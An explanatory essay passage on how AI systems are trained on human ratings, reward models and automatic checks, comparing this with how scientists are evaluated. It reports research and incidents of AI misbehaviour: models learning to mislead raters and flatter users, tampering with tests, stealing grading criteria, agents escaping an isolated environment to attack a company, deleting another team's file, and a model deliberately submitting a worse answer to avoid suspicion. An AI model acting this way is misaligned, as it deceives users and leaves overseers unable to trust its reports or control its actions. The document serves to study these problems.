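A group of theory faculty also wants universities to stop rewarding the number of papers. According to Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026), they urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, and to test how well the candidate understands them. China's 2020 reform also told evaluators to read a small selection of papers, but evaluators could look at the journals' names instead, which is harder to do when they have to interview the candidate about the papers.

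As in China, the limit makes padding less useful but gives the committee more discretion, because it can't rank two people with three papers each by counting. An examiner who wants to help a former student can ask easier questions, so the interviews would need outsiders in the room. The limit also doesn't apply to work from before July 2026. A researcher with 30 older papers can present all of them plus three new ones, while somebody who started a doctorate that summer can present only three.

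## Training AI on human ratings and on models of them

Developers turn a program that predicts text into a helpful chatbot partly by grading its answers. For many requests, such as help with a condolence letter, no automatic check can distinguish good answers from bad ones, so developers ask people to grade them. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns these discretionary judgments into a formula.

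### From comparisons to a score

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes how an AI is trained on human ratings in three steps. First, the AI writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers then use many of these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts what people would pick. Finally, the AI writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the AI to make high-scoring answers more likely. People take no part in this last step because asking someone about every answer would be too slow and expensive.

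If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores rA and rB, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB))

If A scores 2 and the other answer scores 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. A high score therefore means that people would probably prefer the answer to the alternatives, but the answer could still be wrong.

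Without some restraint, the last step can push the AI towards odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

reward = score − c × ln(probability of the answer now / probability under the original model)

Suppose the AI has become 20 times as likely to give a certain answer as it was before training, and c is 0.1. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, so a score of 2 falls to 1.7. The average of this logarithm over the AI's current answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the AI has moved from its starting point. The penalty keeps the AI close to the kind of answers that people rated, where the reward model is most reliable, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the ratings themselves.

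### Misleading the raters

Raters are judges, much like a panel of professors. They can weigh accuracy, clarity and tone as they see fit, and they rarely have enough time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on such judgments makes an AI more accurate or only more convincing.

In their main experiment, a small language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The team trained one version with a reward model based on people's assessments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. 35 paid evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They didn't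 know whether an argument came from before or after training.

The team also trained a model to write programs, which ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check. The team had too few human ratings to train a reward model for this task, so it used two simple software tests that imitated how the students checked programs.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' wrong decisions, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
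|---|---|---|
| Questions, assessments of arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved the outputs, but the share that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. After training with the first reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

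Carelessness doesn't explain this. On the question task, evaluators earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes with both the original model and the trained one. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. But the trained model invented more plausible evidence, picked quotations that seemed to support wrong answers, and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so the students relied on tests they wrote themselves, which the programs often passed.

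When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem seems to come from the flawed reward, not the training method. The models were small and are now old. An evaluator with a whole day would presumably have caught many of the errors, but a developer who needs 100,000 ratings can't pay for a day's work on each one.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that an answer that only looks sourced can't be told from one that is sourced unless somebody checks, and that people collecting preferences usually skip this expensive step. An invented reference can then earn as much reward as a real one without any research.

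Newer AI systems can be more persuasive than human experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a person who tried to change their mind about a British policy question. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved people's agreement by 8.3 percentage points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

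AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People whose partner made more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied.

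This is only indirect evidence about ratings, because the researchers had told the AI to persuade, and the participants were giving their own opinions rather than grading answers. Most of the effect on opinions disappeared within five to ten months, but that does little to protect RLHF, since a rater decides within minutes. A limit on length would leave raters fewer claims to check, but it would also hurt honest answers that need the space.

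### Flattery

Ratings can go wrong even if nobody is fooled about the facts, because people may prefer answers that agree with them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study how training turns this preference into sycophancy, the habit of going along with a user's mistaken belief.

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into the AI's normal behavior. Suppose that 55% of the time, raters prefer an answer that accepts a user's mistake to one that corrects it. By the preference formula, the reward model will score agreement 0.2 points higher. In an idealized version of the training, this multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/c), where c is the weight of the drift penalty. If the original AI accepted the mistake in 20% of its answers, the trained AI will accept it in 65% of them when c is 0.1, and in 93% when c is 0.05.

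Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed a user's error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward model scored the endorsing answers higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers made flattery more common on those questions and less common on the others, which were the majority.

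In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by validating their doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

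OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. Willison (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophantic and annoying".

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the numbers from the evaluations and user trial over the testers' judgment, and later called this "the wrong call".

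The user trial was a poor check because it measured approval, which the new reward signal had also encouraged the model to seek. A few testers who were free to consider any aspect of the model's behavior noticed what the trial had missed. But this is one episode, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. The company now says it will let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the metrics look good.

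Users who rate their own conversations may be particularly poor judges of flattery. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings favor agreement more when the person who asked the question also grades the answer, because that person may share the answer's mistake. The conjecture fits what happened with GPT-4o, but their paper doesn't test it.

The proposed remedy is to subtract just enough points from answers that endorse a mistake to keep training from increasing the flattery. This requires a program that can recognize agreement even when an answer only implies it by what it leaves out. The AI could then learn to flatter in ways the program doesn't recognize.

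### Judgment frozen into a formula

During training, a reward model is very close to a formula metric. It gives the same answer the same score every time, whereas a panel can start discounting a trick once it notices it. Nobody can read the reward model's rule as they can the definition of the h-index, but the training process can obtain as many scores as it needs, which is nearly as useful for gaming the rule as being able to read it.

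The standard measurement of how this goes wrong comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring it with people would have taken an enormous number of ratings, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to predict which answers the large one scored higher, trained an AI to score well on a smaller one, and used the large one to check whether the AI's answers had really improved.

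The answers improved and then got worse, although the smaller model's scores kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the results fit

true reward = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7. By d = 5 it has fallen to 0.98, slightly less than it was at d = 1. It reaches zero at about 7.4, and beyond that point the AI is worse than before training.

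A larger reward model lowers β, which delays the decline. At β = 0.4, the true reward doesn't peak until d ≈ 4.5, where it reaches 1.79. Gao and colleagues also tried two sizes of AI. The larger one exploited the reward model no more than the smaller one did, but both were tiny by current standards.

The decline in true reward suggests that the reward model overrates certain kinds of answers and that training leads the AI to produce them. Random error, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest case, can't explain the decline, because choosing higher scores would then still improve true reward somewhat.

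In these experiments, the drift penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the AI moved from its starting point, but it didn't make the answers better at a given distance. The developer still had to know when to stop, which is difficult when the only score available keeps going up.

Later work has extended these results to some newer methods that train the AI directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, so removing the reward model doesn't remove the problem.

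Gao and colleagues found that more ratings helped, but they had no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable improvement grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They increased that number from 600 to 300,000. By their rule, matching the gain from that increase a second time would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. With their smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fits almost as well and would require 150 million, which is still far too many to collect from careful people.

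The rule also sets a limit on the AI's drift, measured by KL divergence, that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If a developer sets the limit lower, some of what the raters know goes unused, and if it is higher, the AI may start exploiting the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues also used a large reward model in place of people, so neither study shows exactly where the peak would be with real raters.

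### Fresh ratings and several reward models

Developers can repair a reward model by asking people to rate the answers that the AI gives after training. If the AI has found a trick that people dislike, the next reward model, trained on the new ratings, will give that trick lower scores.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of collecting ratings, training a reward model on them and training an AI against that model, using small models and simulated raters. In the first round, heavy training pushed the true reward below zero. By the fourth, it stayed positive even after the AI had drifted just as far from its original version. Training each reward model on all the ratings collected so far worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the AI from its original version in every round was safest, because an AI that had learned to exploit a reward model was hard to correct. The gains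 shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained.

In the simulation, each new batch of ratings came from the model whose scores were treated as the truth. Real raters can share a weakness that new ratings from the same people won't correct. If they prefer flattery, more ratings will only train the reward model to predict that preference more accurately.

Another option is to average the scores of several reward models, as a committee might average its grades. This helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula for how many independent judges a group is worth:

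effective number = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Here J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four AI judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The four judges may be equivalent to somewhat more than 1.5, because the test measured their errors against another AI judge, whose own mistakes make their errors look more alike than they are.

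Averaging the judges' scores still helped a little. In a test on school mathematics problems, a weak AI wrote 32 answers to each problem and the judges picked one. Picking by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer 10% of the time, compared with about 7% for a typical single judge. More elaborate ways of combining the scores were not clearly better.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that trained an AI on the average verdict of four models, including the AI itself. Averaging didn't help enough to keep the verdict reliable. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose at first, but with more training it fell while the average verdict continued to improve.

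*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) helps explain both results. If the reward models are right on average and their errors are independent, the loss from using n of them shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many halves the loss. If they share a bias, adding more of them brings the AI closer to what the biased average scores highest. Reward models often share a bias because developers tend to build them from the same base model, and models trained on the same ratings would all learn the raters' preference for flattery.

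Agreement among the judges doesn't guarantee that they are right either. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. To detect one, somebody has to compare at least some answers with outside evidence, such as a known correct solution.

### The five questions

The table compares human raters with reward models on the five questions used for the evaluation of scientists.

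| | Human raters | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Who can corrupt it? | The developer who instructs the raters, the raters, and an AI that learns what they like | Anyone who can influence the ratings, and the AI it is training |
| What does it cost? | Several minutes of a person's time for each attempt | A little computing for each attempt |
| Does the trick work again? | Often, because many people share the same weaknesses | On every answer that the reward model scores, and often on similar reward models |
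| Who can see it? | Someone with more time or expertise than the raters | Ordinary raters, unless the trick works on them too |
| What does repair take? | More time, better instructions or better tools for the raters | New ratings, a new reward model and usually a fresh start for the AI |

By these standards the reward model is easier to corrupt, mainly because each attempt takes so little effort. It is also easier to repair, because if an AI produces gibberish that scores well, any rater can see the problem, and the next reward model will penalize it.

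Wen and colleagues' results are more worrying because the AI misled both the reward model and the human evaluators. In their question-answering task, the AI trained against a reward model and had no contact with the evaluators, yet it became better at misleading them. A reward model learns from people, so it can have some of the same weaknesses. When it does, human judgment is a poor check on the reward model, much as a panel that relies on citation counts is a poor check on citation counts.

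Developers also decide which signals to train on and how much weight to give each, as OpenAI did when it added users' ratings. A company that earns money from satisfied users has some reason to tolerate flattery from its model, just as a university has some reason to tolerate professors who pad their records when this helps its ranking. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, which suggests that embarrassment can outweigh this incentive when the flattery is obvious, but milder flattery might last much longer.

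### Where the comparison with science fails

Unlike a professor on a hiring committee, a paid rater usually earns the same whichever answer wins and has no personal ties to any of the answers. Most of the damage in RLHF therefore comes from honest mistakes and preferences that raters share. Choosing evaluators by lot or excluding those with personal ties can reduce favoritism in science, but would do little about these problems. Giving raters more time or an expert's help would address the cause more directly.

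There are exceptions. Users who rate their own conversations may enjoy the flattery they reward. Wen and colleagues also note that companies use public ratings such as Chatbot Arena's to advertise their models, which gives the companies a stake in the votes.

A scientist who buys citations knows that it is cheating and may fear exposure. Shame and punishment have no obvious equivalent in AI training, which makes a high-scoring answer more likely whether or not anything in the AI represents it as a trick. Tools for detecting deliberate deception may not help either. Wen and colleagues tried a method that was almost perfect at recognizing faulty programs from a model trained to sabotage its work on cue, but it did little better than chance on their own model. This doesn't prove that the model's internal activity contains no sign of the errors, because the method may not have carried over to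 a new task.

The number of attempts may matter most. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model. A chemist who submitted one application a year would almost never find a flaw that rare by chance. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues generated up to 60,000 answers to a request and kept the one with the highest score. With 60,000 answers, the chance that at least one exploits the flaw is 99.8%. Training can involve millions of attempts, and each success makes similar answers more likely, so a flaw too rare to matter in a university can affect what an AI learns.

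Developers can reverse a bad training run more easily than universities can reverse a bad appointment. They can keep a copy of the original model, discard the bad run and start again with a better reward. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours, while a university that has given someone a permanent post because of bought citations may have to keep that person for decades.

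## Training AI on automatic checks

When an AI writes software or solves mathematics problems, an ordinary program can often check the work in place of human raters and reward models. Such a check is cheap and consistent, and flattery has no effect on it, but it measures only what somebody thought to write into it.

### Tests, known answers and written criteria

The training works as it does with a reward model, except that an automatic check supplies the scores. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program compares the AI's answer with the stored one. For software, it runs the AI's code on sample inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. For a formal proof, a proof checker verifies that each step follows from earlier ones.

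All three are formula metrics. People use their judgment beforehand, when they choose the problems and write the tests. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a guess earns the full reward a quarter of the time, and training then reinforces whatever bad reasoning came before it. A proof checker examines the reasoning itself.

For tasks without such a check, developers can write a list of criteria and have a second AI decide whether each answer meets them. Suppose a reply to somebody with chest pain earns five points for telling them to call an ambulance, three for asking about other symptoms and one for plain language. The points are a formula, but the grader must judge whether a hint late in the reply counts as telling them. The vaguer the criteria, the more the grader decides. The grader decided almost everything under Anthropic's earlier practice (described in Fortune, 2026)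 of training its model, Claude, to follow simple principles such as choosing the least racist or sexist response.

Written criteria are easier to repair than a reward model, because a developer who notices a bad criterion can rewrite it. But they are also easier to game if the AI can see them. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites the evaluation group METR, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode. Its methods included elaborate attempts to steal the grading criteria.

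### Code that passes without working

Suppose a developer asks an AI for a program that computes the h-index from a list of citation counts. The AI can see three tests, and the developer hides two more. One possible program stores the answers to the visible tests. Another counts the papers with at least five citations, which is not the h-index.

| Citations | Test | Correct h-index | Stored answers | Papers with at least 5 citations |
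|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 12, 7, 5, 4, 1 | visible | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10, 10, 10 | visible | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 0 | visible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 8, 2 | hidden | 2 | no answer | 2 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | hidden | 6 | no answer | 7 |

Both programs pass all the visible tests. Either hidden test catches the program that stores answers, but only the last one catches the program that counts papers. The program that counts papers could also be an honest mistake, and the score alone isn't enough to tell.

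*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming problems that make this kind of cheating easy. The AI works in a folder that contains the tests, so it can store the answers in its code, write code that reads them from the test file, or edit the testing script to report success. *EvilGenie* holds back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the AI. These hidden tests did little to improve detection. The most useful safeguard was a form of judgment, an AI judge that was very good at recognizing clear cases.

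AI judges and human inspectors can both be unreliable, though. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in its tasks so that a program can detect when an AI takes one. This gives a reliable count of how often AIs take the planted shortcuts, but an AI may also find others.

### How often AI agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) cheat on ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table gives some of the results, including figures from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

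| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The agent didn't have to fool a test to do this, so the cheating rates cover more than reward hacking in the narrow sense.

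The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the best few models could be partly luck, but luck can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them.

Other tests produce different cheating rates because they offer different opportunities to cheat. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. In its trends report, AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that looks for cheating may miss some cases.

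Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated without any example to copy. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", so showing agents a cheat that was caught can still spread it.

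In July 2026, OpenAI agents cheated on a cybersecurity benchmark by escaping their isolated environment and attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. By comparison, scientists who want more citations usually can't break into the citation database.

### A habit of pleasing the grader

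Developers can fix a test that an AI has learned to cheat, but it would be harder to fix an AI that has learned to ask, in every task, what the grader wants. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this habit reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. An AI that considers storing the test answers, but doesn't because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without reward hacking, like a chemist who would buy citations if nobody checked.

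This habit is hard to measure because, as long as the grader rewards the right behavior, an AI that aims to please the grader acts just like one that aims to do the job. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, addressed this by changing what the AI believed about its grader. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and training manuals, in which the grader preferred one thing and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference in the copies' behavior shows whether the model follows the grader's preferences or the leadership's.

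The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during its training on automatically graded tasks. In one test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
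| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. On questions of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the late version also followed the grader more than the early one did. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and European law, the model's behavior changed comparatively little during training. The model therefore doesn't seem to have become more obedient in general.

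These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the tests covered only certain coding tasks, so the percentages don't describe the product that OpenAI released. The effect also may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. This may be because Olmo had much less of this kind of training, but a single attempt isn't enough to tell.

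There is a theoretical reason to expect some models to develop the habit of working out what the grader rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during training, which Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published in December 2026. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work on every kind of task. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 attempts at one kind of task. A trick specific to that task could earn a reward up to 1,000 times. If the developer spreads the attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task, each specific trick has only ten chances to earn a reward, but working out what the grader rewards still has 1,000. Adding more kinds of test, an obvious way to stop the specific tricks,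 could therefore strengthen the general habit.

Cheating in training may also lead to other misbehavior. Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and others as evidence that training on open reward hacking makes models misbehave more in situations unlike their training. They attribute this to models coming to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. A partial remedy is to tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, so that taking it doesn't also teach disobedience. Faisal mentions August 2026 research by Anthropic that also found that models that had learned to cheat went on to more serious misbehavior.

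A reward-seeking model is hard to repair with more of the same training. If the developer penalizes a lie, the model may learn only that this grader penalizes this lie. It may also learn to hide its behavior. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An economist who keeps self-citations just below the level that gets people flagged does much the same thing.

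### Why a false proof is so hard to pass off

None of this matters much if the only way to get a high grade is to do the work. Proof checkers come closest to that. Lean, the one most popular among mathematicians, is a programming language for writing statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel starts from a few axioms and accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Persuasive writing doesn't help a proof pass, so k is practically zero in the small model of padding. When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as stated is true, regardless of who wrote the proof or why.

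This assumes that the kernel has no bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. An AI could use such a bug to "prove" any statement, even a false one, but Breitner had not seen an AI try this unless somebody asked it to. The defense is to run the same proof through several independent checkers, some of which now come with a proof that they never accept an invalid one. Anyone can also recheck old proofs after a bug is fixed, which isn't possible with a hiring committee's decisions.

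People must still check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's usual symbol for the natural numbers includes zero, so a careless version of the theorem is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a statement but would never accept a proof of it. A statement that is trivially true is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. If somebody required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

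Checking the statement can take a lot of work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. For around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and Xena points out that OpenAI never said it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Another company's AI proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The essential definitions alone take about 5,600 lines, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

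The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was a much easier case. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude that ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four checks:

- The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it.
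- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption hidden in its 17 million lines. Nobody had to read those lines or trust Anthropic.

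### Solving problems and understanding them

This also worries many mathematicians. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* reports that researchers call for urgent action on AI in the Leiden Declaration of 2026, which the International Mathematical Union endorses. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the union's committee on publishing, sees "fantastic possibilities" in AI as a research assistant when it is used honestly, but thinks such use is only a small part of what is going on. Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, welcomed the declaration and said that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding.

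Collas (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians produce "human understanding". If that is the goal, solving a problem is only a proxy for it. When people did all the solving, a solved problem was good evidence that somebody understood something new. An AI can now supply the solution without the understanding, and universities and companies that reward solutions will get more of them. This is an example of Campbell's law that involves no cheating, because every proof can be correct while the number of proofs becomes a worse guide to the progress of mathematics.

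A proof of the Riemann hypothesis can still be useful if no human has understood it. Many published theorems assume the hypothesis, and a correct proof makes them unconditional. Mathematicians can also study the proof. The Lean community ended its certification by saying it looked forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas.

Checkers can also help people with their own research. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains how mathematicians can use AI and Lean to verify and improve their papers. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are generally optimistic about AI and think a well-coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean could greatly expand discovery, but they fear lasting damage if people rush it.

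The worry about understanding seems to be a stronger argument against ranking companies or people by the problems they solve than against having the proofs. No checker can determine whether a theorem was worth proving or whether its author understands it. STOC now requires videos from authors, which returns the judgment of whether they understand their theorems to humans.

### Rules and judgment in Claude's constitution

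AI developers face the same choice between rules and judgment when they decide how a model should behave with users. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long document describing the values and conduct it wants from the model. A spokesperson told Fortune that to use good judgment in new situations, models need to understand why the company wants certain behavior.

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* generally favors judgment over rules. It says judgment can adapt to new situations and weigh competing considerations, but "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". It prefers clear rules when errors would be very costly, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or "when the absence of firm commitments would create exploitable incentives for manipulation".

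The last of these is directly about corruption. Suppose a model decides case by case whether to help with something dangerous. Thousands of users who are refused have a reason to try again with a better story. Once one story works, it will probably work in many other conversations, because everyone is talking to the same model. If the model never helps, whatever the story, inventing stories is pointless, but the model also refuses the occasional person with a good reason. The constitution therefore combines broad principles with a few hard constraints. Yuval Shany discusses this mixture in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI.

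Shany credits the constitution with making Anthropic's choices more open to scrutiny, including uncomfortable ones such as generally putting the company's interests ahead of users'. Outsiders can compare Claude's conduct with the published text, but Anthropic writes the text and can change it. Anthropic also has to use graders of some kind to train the model to follow it. A model that had learned only to score well with those graders could follow the constitution throughout training and abandon it wherever it predicted that no one would check.
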